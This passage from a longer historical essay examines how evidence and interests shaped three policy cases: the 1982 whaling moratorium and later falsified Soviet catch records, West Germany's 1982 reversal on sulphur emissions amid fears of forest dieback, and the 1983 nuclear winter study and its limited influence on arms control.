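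Better whale counts might not have persuaded the whaling companies to catch fewer whales. By 1975 the mathematician Colin Clark had shown that when a stock grows more slowly than invested money, its owners can earn more by killing the animals and investing the proceeds. A whale population that grows by at most 5 per cent a year is a poor investment for a company that can earn 10 per cent elsewhere. Conservation had a high abatement cost for such a company, even if everyone else complied.

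### Uncertainty changes sides

In 1929 a scientific council urged governments to limit whaling before research was complete, but no treaty then gave them the means to do so. The idea returned in 1972, when the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. Opponents of whaling now argued that whalers should not catch any whales if nobody could say what catch was safe.

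The commission's Scientific Committee opposed a blanket moratorium because it thought this would repeat the mistake of the blue whale unit by treating many different stocks as one, and would cut off the data that scientists got from dead whales. The commission rejected the moratorium, but it replaced the unit with limits for each species, and in 1974 it agreed on the New Management Procedure.

Under this procedure, scientists sorted each stock into one of three classes by comparing its present size with its original size. Stocks below about half their original number got a quota of zero. The commission later extended the zero quota to unexploited stocks about which scientists knew too little, which stopped Japan from opening a new hunt for Bryde's whales.

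The procedure worked reasonably well for stocks that whalers had obviously ruined. For the others it required N, K and r, which were the numbers in dispute. By the late 1970s the main target in the Antarctic was the minke, a small whale that the fleets had largely ignored while bigger ones were available. The Scientific Committee could not calculate its sustainable yield, so the commission relied on "replacement yield", the catch that leaves a stock the same size at the end of the year. In the simple formula this is the same as sustainable yield, and just as hard to estimate. A campaigners' newsletter in the archive of ASOC (2021), an Antarctic conservation coalition, describes a meeting at which the committee corrected an error in these calculations and found that the previous year's quotas had been much too high. Japan asked for the old quotas anyway and argued that the sightings estimates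 were too low.

### The vote of July 1982

Members made 29 proposals for a moratorium between 1972 and 1982, and the commission adopted one. On 23 July 1982 it voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and received one more than the 24 required.

Goodman (2017) writes in *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* that the committee had not advised that a moratorium was necessary. Goodman has served on Japan's delegation and works for the institute that ran its research whaling, but Canada, which no longer whaled commercially, had made the same point. Fisheries and Oceans Canada said the country had voted against earlier moratorium proposals because the committee had made no clear, scientifically justified recommendation. Supporters could reply that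 the committee had also been unable to give a safe catch for many stocks, so the lack of a recommendation did not show that whaling was safe.

New members made the majority possible. Twenty-four countries voted on a proposed ban on sperm whaling in 1980, and 37 took part in the 1982 vote. Goodman says that opponents of whaling recruited countries to reach a three-quarters majority. Most of the newcomers had no whaling industry and lost nothing by voting yes. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* recounts that the eight members that still had a whaling industry strongly opposed the moratorium. Governments with the same evidence therefore split largely according to what they stood to lose. Many voters in the non-whaling countries also objected to whaling as cruel, whatever the size of the stocks.

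Evidence of depletion probably explains most of the closures before the moratorium. By 1981 the commission had stopped the hunting of every large whale in the Antarctic except the minke. The moratorium extended protection there to minkes, the species for which the evidence of harm was weakest. That step owed more to the new members and a general distrust of quotas than to evidence of depletion. The distrust was itself a response to evidence, since the commission had set limits too high for decades. M. J. Peterson later studied whaling to test how much influence experts have.

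American trade threats mattered most after the vote. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium, so it did not bind them. US laws of 1971 and 1979 let the government restrict fish imports from countries that undermined the commission's rules and required it to cut those countries' fishing rights in American waters. In 1984 Japan agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988 if the United States did not impose these penalties, and it withdrew its objection in 1987. The threats made continued whaling more costly but did not settle the argument about whale numbers.

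### False records and an unused formula

In 1993 Russian scientists revealed that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch reports for decades. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report a third of them. In the Antarctic they killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710. Two fleets killed about 25,000 of these humpbacks in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, shortly before the three experts began their analysis. Anyone who trusted the official figures would have had to explain the collapse in humpback numbers some other way, perhaps by assuming that the whales bred very slowly.

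In the North Pacific, Soviet whalers killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The International Whaling Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males. It lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt females, which were in fact more depleted.

Japan also falsified data. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko 2016) compares Soviet and Japanese records of female sperm whales caught in the southern hemisphere before 1972. The true Soviet records show that 2.8 per cent were of legal length, while Japan reported 98.5 per cent, most of them no more than 40 centimetres above the minimum.

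International observers could have caught some of the false reporting. The members had agreed in principle to an observer scheme by 1959 but did not start one until 1972, partly because the Soviet Union tied it to the dispute over quota shares. In hindsight, the false records strengthen the case for a moratorium, because a ban is easier to police than a quota. An outsider can detect a breach of a ban by seeing a fleet hunt, without having to count its catch. But the revelations came eleven years after the vote, so they cannot have caused it.

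The moratorium was supposed to be temporary, and the Scientific Committee spent eight years developing a safer way to set quotas, the Revised Management Procedure. It requires only past catches and survey counts with their margins of error, and a wider margin produces a lower quota. The developers tested it on simulated whale populations, including some for which the data were wrong. The procedure addressed the uncertainty that had justified the moratorium, but the commission hesitated to accept it. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest in 1993 because opponents of whaling would not accept advice that might allow some catches. Ruud had resigned earlier because whaling states ignored advice to catch less.

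The commission adopted the formula in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial quota, because members could not agree on inspection rules and many did not want whaling to resume. Norway, which resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its objection to the moratorium, used the formula to set its own quotas. Holt reports that when the resulting quotas were too low for its industry, Norway adjusted the formula's settings and nearly doubled the quotas.

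### Japan leaves

After 1987 Japan continued to hunt minke whales in the Antarctic under a clause that lets any member issue itself permits to kill whales for research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme did not meet the terms of that clause. In 2018 Japan proposed a package of reforms that would have allowed commercial whaling again, but lost the vote 41 to 27, with 2 abstentions, according to the campaign group EIA.

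Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the whaling convention, and its membership ended on 30 June 2019. The convention required Japan to give notice by 1 January but not to give reasons. The Japanese government still said it was leaving because science had confirmed that certain stocks were abundant and the commission would not act on this. The claim about abundant stocks was serious, but no new finding prompted the decision, which came after Japan lost a vote. Leaving also meant giving up the research permits, so Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic. It resumed commercial hunting in its own waters.

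Japan, Norway and Iceland were the three countries still hunting whales commercially in 2026, according to Kämmerer (2026) in *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*. The International Whaling Commission, which now has 89 members, met in Hobart that autumn. Antigua and Barbuda and four other states proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the resolution on the last day, according to Kessler (2026) in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*.

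Iceland may stop whaling before the commission changes its position. Williams (2026) reports in *Iceland towards ban on whaling* that Iceland allowed its whalers to catch 150 fin whales and 168 minkes in 2026, but that its government plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban commercial whaling permanently.

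## Acid rain, dying forests and West Germany's reversal, 1967–1994

Most governments in the whaling dispute held to the position that suited their interests, but West Germany changed its position on acid rain. In 1979 it helped keep binding limits out of a European treaty on air pollution. By 1983 it was pressing other countries to accept them, because many West Germans had come to believe that their forests were dying. The alarm led to some of the deepest pollution cuts in Europe, although the forests did not die as forecast.

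### From the chimney to the lake

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which burns to sulphur dioxide. In the air this gas combines with oxygen and water to form sulphuric acid:

2 SO₂ + O₂ + 2 H₂O → 2 H₂SO₄

The acid falls in rain, snow and fog, while some of the gas settles directly on leaves and soil. The gas can take days to turn into acid, so wind may carry the sulphur hundreds of kilometres before it lands. A drop of one unit on the pH scale means ten times as much acid. Unpolluted rain has a pH of about 5.6. Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) put the average for West German rain at 4.1, about 30 times as acidic.

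Tall chimneys had reduced local pollution but made pollution farther away worse. After the London smog of December 1952 killed thousands of people, British inspectors relied mainly on tall chimneys to dilute sulphur dioxide, and other countries built them too. Semb describes in *Sulphur dioxide* how street-level air improved during the 1960s while Europe's total emissions rose steeply.

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published a newspaper article titled "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations of Europe". He used data from stations that Swedish researchers had set up to study the nutrients rain brought to crops. Rain and rivers had become markedly more acidic within about ten years, and Odén blamed sulphur from other countries. Officials at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly Western industrial states, thought sulphur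 dioxide was a local problem. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019), in *Acid rain and air pollution*, recount that the Swedish delegate persuaded them only when he pointed out that radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests had crossed continents.

Eleven countries then joined an OECD programme, from 1972 to 1977, to measure how much sulphur moved between countries. Its scientists listed each country's emissions, measured sulphur in air and rain, and used weather records to calculate where the emissions had gone. The resulting tables, called "blame matrices", have a column for each country that emits sulphur and a row for each one that receives it. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a history by people who took part in the negotiations, reprints a later table for the year 2000. In it, Norway received 74,300 tonnes of sulphur, of which only 3,700 came from Norway itself and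 13,300 came from Britain.

The programme established reasonably well where the pollution came from, at least for Scandinavia's lakes, but did not settle who should pay to reduce it. In 1977 an editorial in *Nature* called acid rain a million-dollar problem with a billion-dollar solution, comparing the value of the lost fish with the cost of cleaning power-station smoke. Erik Lykke, a Norwegian official, replied that this comparison left out the damage that countries like Britain were doing to their own buildings, crops and health.

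### A treaty without limits

In November 1979, 34 governments and the European Economic Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. The agreement owed much to the Cold War. The Soviet Union wanted a high-level European meeting on the environment and needed a subject for it, while Norway wanted help against acid rain. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet negotiator, writes in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that Soviet scientists had also found that several times more acid blew into the western Soviet Union than out of it.

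The Nordic countries proposed specific cuts, with some Soviet support. Most Western governments refused, partly because they did not believe the Eastern bloc would make its share of the cuts. Britain doubted that sulphur travelled so far, and West Germany and France argued that few countries really cared about the problem. Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, which burned a lot of high-sulphur coal, did not want firm commitments either. The governments agreed on a framework convention whose parties would "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent" air pollution. Some Western governments kept an article on future protocols out of the convention.

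The fish were dying in other countries' lakes, so cutting sulphur emissions would cost West Germans money and, as far as they knew, bring them little benefit.

### Ulrich's forecast

Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen, had spent years measuring what entered and left the forest soil in the Solling hills. Calcium and similar elements in soil neutralize acid, and weathering rock slowly replaces them. Ulrich and his colleagues reported in 1979 that polluted air was delivering acid faster than the soil could neutralize it, and that the acid was releasing aluminium from soil minerals in a form that can poison tree roots.

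In November 1981 Der Spiegel, West Germany's leading news magazine, began a three-part series on the dying forests. Ulrich told the magazine that the first great forests "will die out within the next five years" and could not be saved. Peter Schütt, a Munich forest botanist, described spruces that died within weeks. According to the magazine, walkers had not noticed because foresters routinely felled and removed sick trees.

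Sprinz and Wahl report in *Reversing Course* that experts in the federal ministries already knew by the late 1970s that emissions from tall chimneys were acidifying distant soils. This had little effect on policy until the press began covering the dying forests. Dieter Jost, who represented West Germany in the negotiations, also thought magazine coverage had done more to alert the public than all the earlier scientific papers.

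The government's position changed within months. At a conference on acidification in Stockholm in June 1982, the West German interior minister urged the other members of the 1979 convention to limit emissions at the source and harmonize their standards. The British environment secretary, Michael Heseltine, had refused to attend, as Jackman reported that April in *Ten billion dying trees*. The junior minister who went instead told Parliament that the conference had agreed further action was "urgently needed" (Hansard, 1982).

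On 1 September the West German cabinet decided that large furnaces should normally emit no more than 400 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of waste gas. Earlier rules had applied mainly to new plants, but this limit also covered existing plants. Owners of old coal-fired power stations would generally have to refit them within ten years or replace them within five. The government issued the rules in 1983 as the Ordinance on Large Combustion Plants, which covered the plants that emitted about 70 per cent of the country's sulphur dioxide. The Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency, credits the ordinance with a fall of 89 per cent in the western states by 1993.

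### Why Bonn changed its mind

The official forest surveys cannot explain the change, because the first nationwide figure came out in autumn 1982, after the cabinet's decision. It classed 7.7 per cent of the forest area as damaged. The surveys of 1983 and 1984 classed 10 and then 17 per cent as at least moderately ill, which probably helped keep the new policy in place. Inspectors in such surveys looked for thin crowns and yellow needles, which drought, frost and insects can also cause.

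The government also did not believe that scientists had proved why the forests were dying. In a reply to the opposition on 7 September 1982, printed in the Bundestag's *Luftverunreinigung, saurer Regen und Waldsterben* (1982), it wrote that several factors were at work and that nobody had established which were primary. Scientists discussed air pollution more than any other explanation. The government said it would act despite the gaps in knowledge.

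West Germany resisted the evidence about Scandinavian fish for a decade, but changed its policy in less than a year in response to weaker evidence about German trees. Whose property was at risk evidently mattered more than the strength of the evidence.

The rise of the Green party is the main rival explanation. Sprinz and Wahl rate its influence as extremely high. The Greens first won seats in the federal parliament in March 1983, too late to vote on the cabinet's decision, but they had already done well in state elections and frightened the larger parties into rewriting their programmes. Helmut Schmidt, a Social Democrat, was chancellor in September 1982. Helmut Kohl, a Christian Democrat, succeeded him a month later, and Kohl's interior minister, a Bavarian conservative, fought hard for the ordinance. Fear of losing votes to the Greens helps explain why both governments moved so fast. But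 alarm about the forests was also one reason people voted Green, so it makes little sense to treat the two as separate causes.

West Germany also wanted its competitors to bear the same costs. In June 1982, days before the Stockholm conference, it asked the European Community to require emission limits in every member state, and it later pushed for a Community directive on large plants. This motive explains why West Germany wanted other countries to clean up their power stations, but not why it wanted to clean up its own. It also had an environmental reason to want international rules, because about half the sulphur that fell on it came from abroad. A similar amount of West German sulphur fell on other countries.

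The low cost made the decision easier. One estimate put the cost of a 30 per cent cut at 1.4 billion marks a year, around 0.05 per cent of national income. West German engineers had adapted Japanese equipment for removing sulphur from smoke, and their companies could hope to export it. But the country had opened its first desulphurisation plant in 1971, so the technology alone cannot explain a reversal eleven years later. Without the alarm about the forests, West Germany would probably still have cut its sulphur emissions eventually, but later and with more exemptions for old plants.

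### Thirty per cent

At the convention's first formal meeting, in June 1983, the Nordic countries proposed that every party cut its sulphur emissions by 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993. West Germany now supported them. Ten governments committed to the target in Ottawa in March 1984, and many Eastern European governments accepted it in Munich that June.

Jost recalls in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that officials in Munich settled on the 30 per cent target in an afternoon and evening. They used a simple calculation rather than research on forests or lakes. Cleaning equipment removed 80 to 95 per cent of the sulphur from a power station's smoke, and fitting it to every plant would lower most countries' total emissions by about 30 per cent. The American and British governments objected that the target had no scientific justification. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish negotiator who wanted the cut, later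 admitted that they were right.

The Soviet Union could accept the target with little extra effort because it was already converting power stations to natural gas and expected its emissions in Europe to fall by at least 43 per cent. It would not publish a map of its emissions, which would have shown where its industry was, so the protocol let a country cut either its emissions or the amount that crossed its borders. Björkbom suspects that the Soviet Union also hoped a friendly gesture on acid rain would appeal to West Germans who opposed the new American missiles NATO was about to station in their country.

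About twenty countries signed the protocol in Helsinki in July 1985, but Britain, Poland and the United States did not. In *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta later used these positions to test whether national interests predict support for a treaty. Every party to the protocol met the target, and together they cut emissions by more than half. But some countries outside the protocol did about as well, and many of the cuts came from nuclear power, gas and, in the east, the collapse of heavy industry after 1989.

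Britain changed its position and supported the next protocol, in 1994. A joint research programme by the British, Norwegian and Swedish scientific academies had concluded that acid rain did kill fish. According to Semb, the chairman of Britain's state electricity company then had to tell the prime minister that Norway's complaints were well founded. That made it hard for Britain to go on denying responsibility. Björkbom gives more weight to the government's defeat of the coal miners' union in the mid-1980s, which freed it to break up the state energy industry. Power companies could then burn North Sea gas, which contains very little sulphur. The research probably removed Britain's argument for refusing to join the protocol, and the switch to gas made it affordable to cut emissions.

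### How much acid an ecosystem can bear

Requiring every country to cut sulphur emissions by the same percentage ignores the fact that a tonne of sulphur does more harm in some places than in others. Industry and negotiators both wanted a better basis for cuts, and from 1988 the parties worked with critical loads. A critical load is the most of a pollutant that can be deposited on an ecosystem without changing it unacceptably. For a forest soil, it depends mainly on how fast weathering rock supplies calcium and similar elements to neutralize the acid. Critical loads are low in much of Scandinavia because the soils there neutralize little acid. Scientists can measure the chemistry, but deciding which changes are unacceptable is partly a political choice.

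The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, built a computer model called RAINS that combined the critical loads with the blame matrices. For any place, the model adds up what arrives from every country:

deposition = sum over all countries of (emissions × share that lands there)

It then searches for the combination of national cuts that brings deposition down to a chosen target at the lowest total cost.

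Suppose countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year, and removing 1,000 tonnes costs 1 million marks in either country. A lies upwind of a district of sensitive lakes, which receives 20 per cent of A's sulphur but only 5 per cent of B's. The lakes therefore receive 25,000 tonnes a year, but their critical load is 5,000 tonnes.

| Plan | Cut in A (tonnes) | Cut in B (tonnes) | Sulphur reaching the lakes (tonnes) | Yearly cost (marks) |
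|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0 | 0 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Both cut 40% | 40,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 80 million |
| Both cut 48% | 48,000 | 48,000 | 13,000 | 96 million |
| Only A cuts, by 60% | 60,000 | 0 | 13,000 | 60 million |

The last plan protects the lakes better than equal cuts of 40 per cent and costs a quarter less, but it is unattractive to A, which pays for all of it. In practice, each further tonne costs more to remove than the one before, so the cheapest plan usually requires cuts in several countries.

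Even under the last plan, deposition on the lakes stays well above their critical load. The negotiators of the 1994 protocol faced the same difficulty. No affordable set of cuts would have protected every ecosystem, so they aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap between deposition and the critical load in the worst-affected areas. In the example the gap is 20,000 tonnes, and closing 60 per cent of it brings deposition down to 13,000 tonnes.

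The protocol set very unequal national targets; Patt cites cuts of 87 per cent for Germany and 4 per cent for Greece. The model gave governments a reason for such differences that they could all check, which helped them to agree. It probably did not lead Germany to cut more, because the German government had announced a goal of 84 per cent seven months before it signed the protocol and expected to comply through existing laws.

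### The forests that survived

The five-year period in Ulrich's forecast ended in 1986. In the second half of the 1980s official surveys classed 15 to 20 per cent of West German forests as seriously ill, about the same share as in 1984, and no general collapse followed. The federal government had meanwhile paid for about 660 research projects on forest damage. They pointed to a mixture of causes, including air pollution, but scientists never agreed on how much each contributed. By 1980 a large Norwegian programme had firmly linked acid rain to the loss of fish but had found no significant effect on Norway's forests.

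Whole forests died along the borders of East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, where power stations burned high-sulphur brown coal. The environmental group BUND Naturschutz took journalists and other visitors to see them, sometimes two or three times a month, as it recalls in *Waldsterben 1.0 in den 1980er Jahren*. The visitors saw the effects of extreme pollution, but West German forests were mostly getting much smaller doses.

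The German government later credited its emission laws with the forests' recovery, a claim that The Independent reported with some scepticism. The claim is partly plausible, since emissions had already fallen by more than 30 per cent between 1980 and 1986 and went on falling. But Ulrich's forecast was wrong even if the laws helped, because he had said that the first forests were already beyond help. And if, as he argued, the harm came from acid that had built up in the soil over decades, a few years of cleaner air would not have undone it. Grennfelt and colleagues, who call the alarms "often exaggerated", expect past emissions to go on affecting ecosystems for decades.

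The failed forecast does not show that the pollution was harmless to trees. Thirty more years of emissions at the 1980 level might have damaged far more forest. No one can test this, because no comparable region of West Germany kept running its old power stations without filters.

There were good reasons for the cuts apart from the forests. Polluted air was corroding buildings and other materials, at a cost to West Germany of 3 to 4 billion marks a year. If that damage fell in proportion to emissions, a 30 per cent cut would save roughly 1 billion marks a year, most of the cut's estimated cost, before counting any benefit to health or lakes. In March 1983 the government's own Council of Environmental Advisers argued that coal-fired power stations should already have had sulphur filters. But it doubted the explanation for the forest damage, and warned that a policy based only on that explanation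 could lose credibility if it proved wrong. An OECD study had found in 1981 that damage to buildings was comparable to the cost of cutting emissions, but there is little sign that it changed any government's mind.

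## Nuclear winter and arms control, 1982 to today

In 1983 five American scientists calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze land across much of the northern hemisphere. Nobody can test this forecast of nuclear winter without fighting a nuclear war, whereas West Germans could test Bernhard Ulrich's forecast about their forests by waiting five years. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both mentioned the finding. Some of the scientists who study nuclear winter believe it helped to end the nuclear arms race, but the records from the time give that belief little support.

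### From burning cities to lost harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area, directly through its heat and indirectly by breaking gas lines and fuel tanks. The fires produce black, sooty smoke. Most of it stays in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, until rain washes it out within days or weeks. If the fires merge into a firestorm, some of the soot may reach the stratosphere, where there is no rain and it can stay for years. Sunlight also warms the soot and the air around it, which can lift it higher.

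With the sun overhead, the share of direct sunlight that gets through a layer of soot is

share = exp(−τ)

Here τ, the absorption depth, is the mass of smoke above each square metre multiplied by the area of sunlight that each gram absorbs. If τ is 3, the share is exp(−3), or about 5 per cent.

The astronomer and broadcaster Carl Sagan, one of the five scientists, gave the figures for a rough calculation in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*. In his main scenario, 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities burn. Each square centimetre holds 10 grams of fuel, and 1.1 per cent of what burns rises as smoke, or 13 million tonnes. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs, with less fuel but smokier fires, add 124 million tonnes. Spread evenly over the northern hemisphere, the smoke amounts to 0.54 grams per square metre. If each gram absorbs the light falling on 5.5 square metres, a value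 chosen here for illustration, τ is about 3.

| Smoke (million tonnes) | τ | Direct sunlight that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 137 | 3 | 5% |
| 274 | 6 | 0.25% |

Doubling the smoke from 137 million tonnes cuts the remaining light by a factor of twenty, so the result depends heavily on how much smoke the fires produce.

Under the smoke, the ground keeps losing heat but gets little sunlight, so land cools within days. The oceans store so much heat that they cool by only a few degrees, which keeps coasts milder than continental interiors. Crops fail well before the ground freezes. Sagan cites an estimate that a drop of 12 to 15°C would eliminate the American wheat and maize harvests. The eruption of the Tambora volcano in 1815 lowered the world's average temperature by only about 1°C, yet Europe and North America had hard freezes the following summer.

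### The 1983 study

The idea of nuclear winter grew out of research on other subjects. In 1980 scientists proposed that dust from a meteor impact had killed off more than half of all species, and others were studying dust storms on Mars. In 1981 the Swedish journal *Ambio* asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about what nuclear war might do to the ozone layer. He and John Birks found that smoke could be a serious problem too, and published their article in June 1982.

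Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, then estimated the cooling from several dozen hypothetical wars, five of which Sagan describes. They announced their results at a conference in Washington that began on 31 October 1983, and *Science* published the paper on 23 December.

| War | Total yield (megatons) | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry |
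|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% |
| Military targets only, no fires | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Military targets only, with much more dust | 5,000 | 700 | 0% |
| Largest war, with much more dust | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% |

For many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, the team calculated that land temperatures would fall by up to about 40°C, to between −15 and −25°C. The biggest surprise was the cities-only war, which used 0.8 per cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals but reduced daylight to a few per cent of normal, as did the main scenario with fifty times the yield. Sagan estimated very roughly that a few hundred explosions over cities, or 100 million tonnes of smoke, would be enough to cause severe cooling.

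The team used a one-dimensional model, which treats a single column of air as the average for the whole hemisphere. It left out seasons, winds that carry smoke sideways and sea air that warms the land. The team also assumed the smoke was spread evenly over the hemisphere from the start, which made temperatures fall too fast. Sagan acknowledged that winds might reduce a 40°C drop to 30°C. But he thought other simplifications made the results too mild, because heated smoke might stay in the air longer than the model allowed.

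### What better models changed

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had reached a similar result in August 1983. Their internal study appears in William Burr's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a National Security Archive collection of declassified records. They estimated that a war with about 6,300 warheads could cool the interiors of continents by up to 30°C, but stressed that they had had to assume a great deal. The Pentagon's experts had never considered how smoke would affect the climate. One adviser to Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, admitted that the department and scientists in general "ought to be a bit chagrined".

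The Pentagon paid the National Academy of Sciences for an independent assessment, which the academy released in December 1984 and published as a book in 1985. The academy's committee found a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone. It also listed the main unknowns, including how much sunlight-absorbing smoke large fires produce and how high it rises.

Three-dimensional models, which include winds, oceans and seasons, gave milder results. In May 1985 Michael MacCracken of Livermore described simulations with 150 million tonnes of smoke. Temperatures still fell sharply in several regions, but from summer warmth instead of a yearly average, and he found no sign of a long deep freeze. *Nuclear Winter: Implications for civil defense*, a later review, put the cooling at 15 to 25°C after a summer war and a few degrees after a winter one. By 1986 the climate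 modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider were comparing the likely result to autumn.

Even the milder cooling, a 15°C drop in summer, is enough to destroy a harvest. In 1988 a panel working for the US government simulated maize and soybean growth. It found a high chance of complete crop failure as far south as 36°N, roughly the latitude of Nashville, if temperatures fell by that much for even one month of the growing season. According to Burr, the panel's report got no notice at the time.

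### One finding, opposite conclusions

In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan argued that governments had to quickly cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical magazine article, gives his target as fewer than 1,000 weapons worldwide, at a time when the United States and the Soviet Union had close to 50,000. Sagan also argued that the weapons could be useless for a first strike. Even a successful one could be suicidal if the victim never fired back, because the smoke would spread over the attacker's own country.

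Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), found that hawks and doves had both responded ideologically to the nuclear winter finding, while a group in the centre was more flexible. Hawks used the finding to argue for new weapons, limited nuclear attacks and missile defence. Doves used it to argue for arms control or disarmament, or for relying on mutual assured destruction, in which each side's ability to destroy the other deters both.

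The finding could support so many policies partly because of the threshold. A country that cuts its sulphur emissions by 30 per cent somewhat reduces the damage from acid rain. But if a few hundred burning cities are enough to cause a nuclear winter, cutting 50,000 weapons to 25,000 hardly reduces the danger, so a government has little reason to accept the drawbacks of a modest treaty. Only a cut of about 98 per cent would have met Sagan's target, and neither government thought it could safely go that far.

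The Pentagon made a version of this argument in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985), a report that Congress had demanded. Weinberger wrote that the arms reductions achievable in the near term were unlikely to do much to limit the consequences of a large war. He accepted that some cooling was possible but thought nobody could predict it "even in gross terms". He had some reason to be cautious, because a new analysis of forest and grassland fires had found 30 to 300 times less smoke than TTAPS had assumed for such fires, though it did not cover cities.

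Weinberger concluded that existing policy was "fundamentally sound". He argued that more accurate weapons with smaller yields would start fewer fires, and that even a single layer of missile defence might reduce the climatic effects more than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept. The second claim is weak. If the Soviet Union aimed 2,000 warheads at targets in or near cities, a defence would have to stop 85 per cent of them to hold the number of explosions to 300. It would also not stop American warheads from exploding in Soviet cities, and the smoke from those explosions would reach the United States too. Weinberger answered that the United States did not target population, but Sagan had already pointed out that many military and industrial targets are in or near cities.

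Some analysts did propose changes. In January 1985, Jeremiah Gertler of the RAND Corporation suggested that planners avoid highly combustible cities. He also warned that NATO allies might doubt an American promise to defend them with weapons that could freeze the United States. The Pentagon's standard estimates of bomb damage left out fire. By the late 1980s the physicist Harold Brode had developed a way to include it, but military officials rejected his method, mainly because they could reach the required level of damage without counting fires.

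Research money was also short. An interagency committee discussed spending $50 million over five years, but the agencies found only $2 million in new funds for 1986. That year the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress, called nuclear winter plausible but uncertain. The White House science office complained that the GAO was giving the theory too much validity.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and the missiles in Europe

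Reagan took the idea more seriously than his defense secretary. In February 1984 he told Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, that a nuclear winter was "theoretically possible". A year later, in an interview with *The New York Times*, he recalled the cold summer after Tambora and asked, "if one volcano can do that, what are we talking about" in a nuclear war. These remarks show that he knew of the finding and found it believable, but not that it changed his mind. He had already been saying since 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, and his missile-defense plan dated from March 1983.

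In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, Gorbachev said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He could easily have known of the results, since Sagan had thanked several Soviet scientists for confirming them, including Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov, who later arranged for American seismometers in Kazakhstan. But Gorbachev was speaking some fifteen years after the events, when he led an international environmental organisation, and he did not connect the models to a particular decision.

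An American intelligence assessment from December 1984, reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, describes Soviet leaders' private views on nuclear winter as "not known". The analysts thought Soviet research added little, partly because the fastest Soviet scientific computer had less than a tenth of the effective speed of an American Cray. They expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy and saw Soviet public statements about nuclear winter as useful propaganda. Their conclusions may not have applied to Gorbachev, who took power three months later.

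The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Nuclear winter research could not have influenced the basic American offer, although people who credit it with ending the arms race often cite the treaty. Reagan had proposed eliminating the longer-range missiles in this group in November 1981, seven months before Crutzen and Birks published their article.

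The Soviet position was the one that changed, and several factors explain this better than nuclear winter research does. From late 1983 the United States stationed new missiles in Western Europe, some of which could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes. The Soviet economy was struggling, and Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. The Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 gave him direct experience of a nuclear disaster. He had also refused to agree to anything else until Washington limited its missile-defence programme, but he dropped that condition for the INF talks in February 1987. His scientists' advice that cheap countermeasures could defeat missile defences probably made this easier, so evidence about missile defence may have contributed more to the treaty than evidence about the climate.

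The terms of the INF Treaty also count against the nuclear-winter explanation. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, which had carried only a few per cent of their nuclear warheads, and kept far more than enough warheads to burn every large city in the northern hemisphere. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons still allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Without the 1983 study, the INF Treaty would very probably have been agreed at about the same time and on the same terms. The study may have strengthened Gorbachev's general wish to get rid of nuclear weapons, but no known record from the time shows that it changed a Soviet negotiating position.

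### Smaller wars and the same uncertainty

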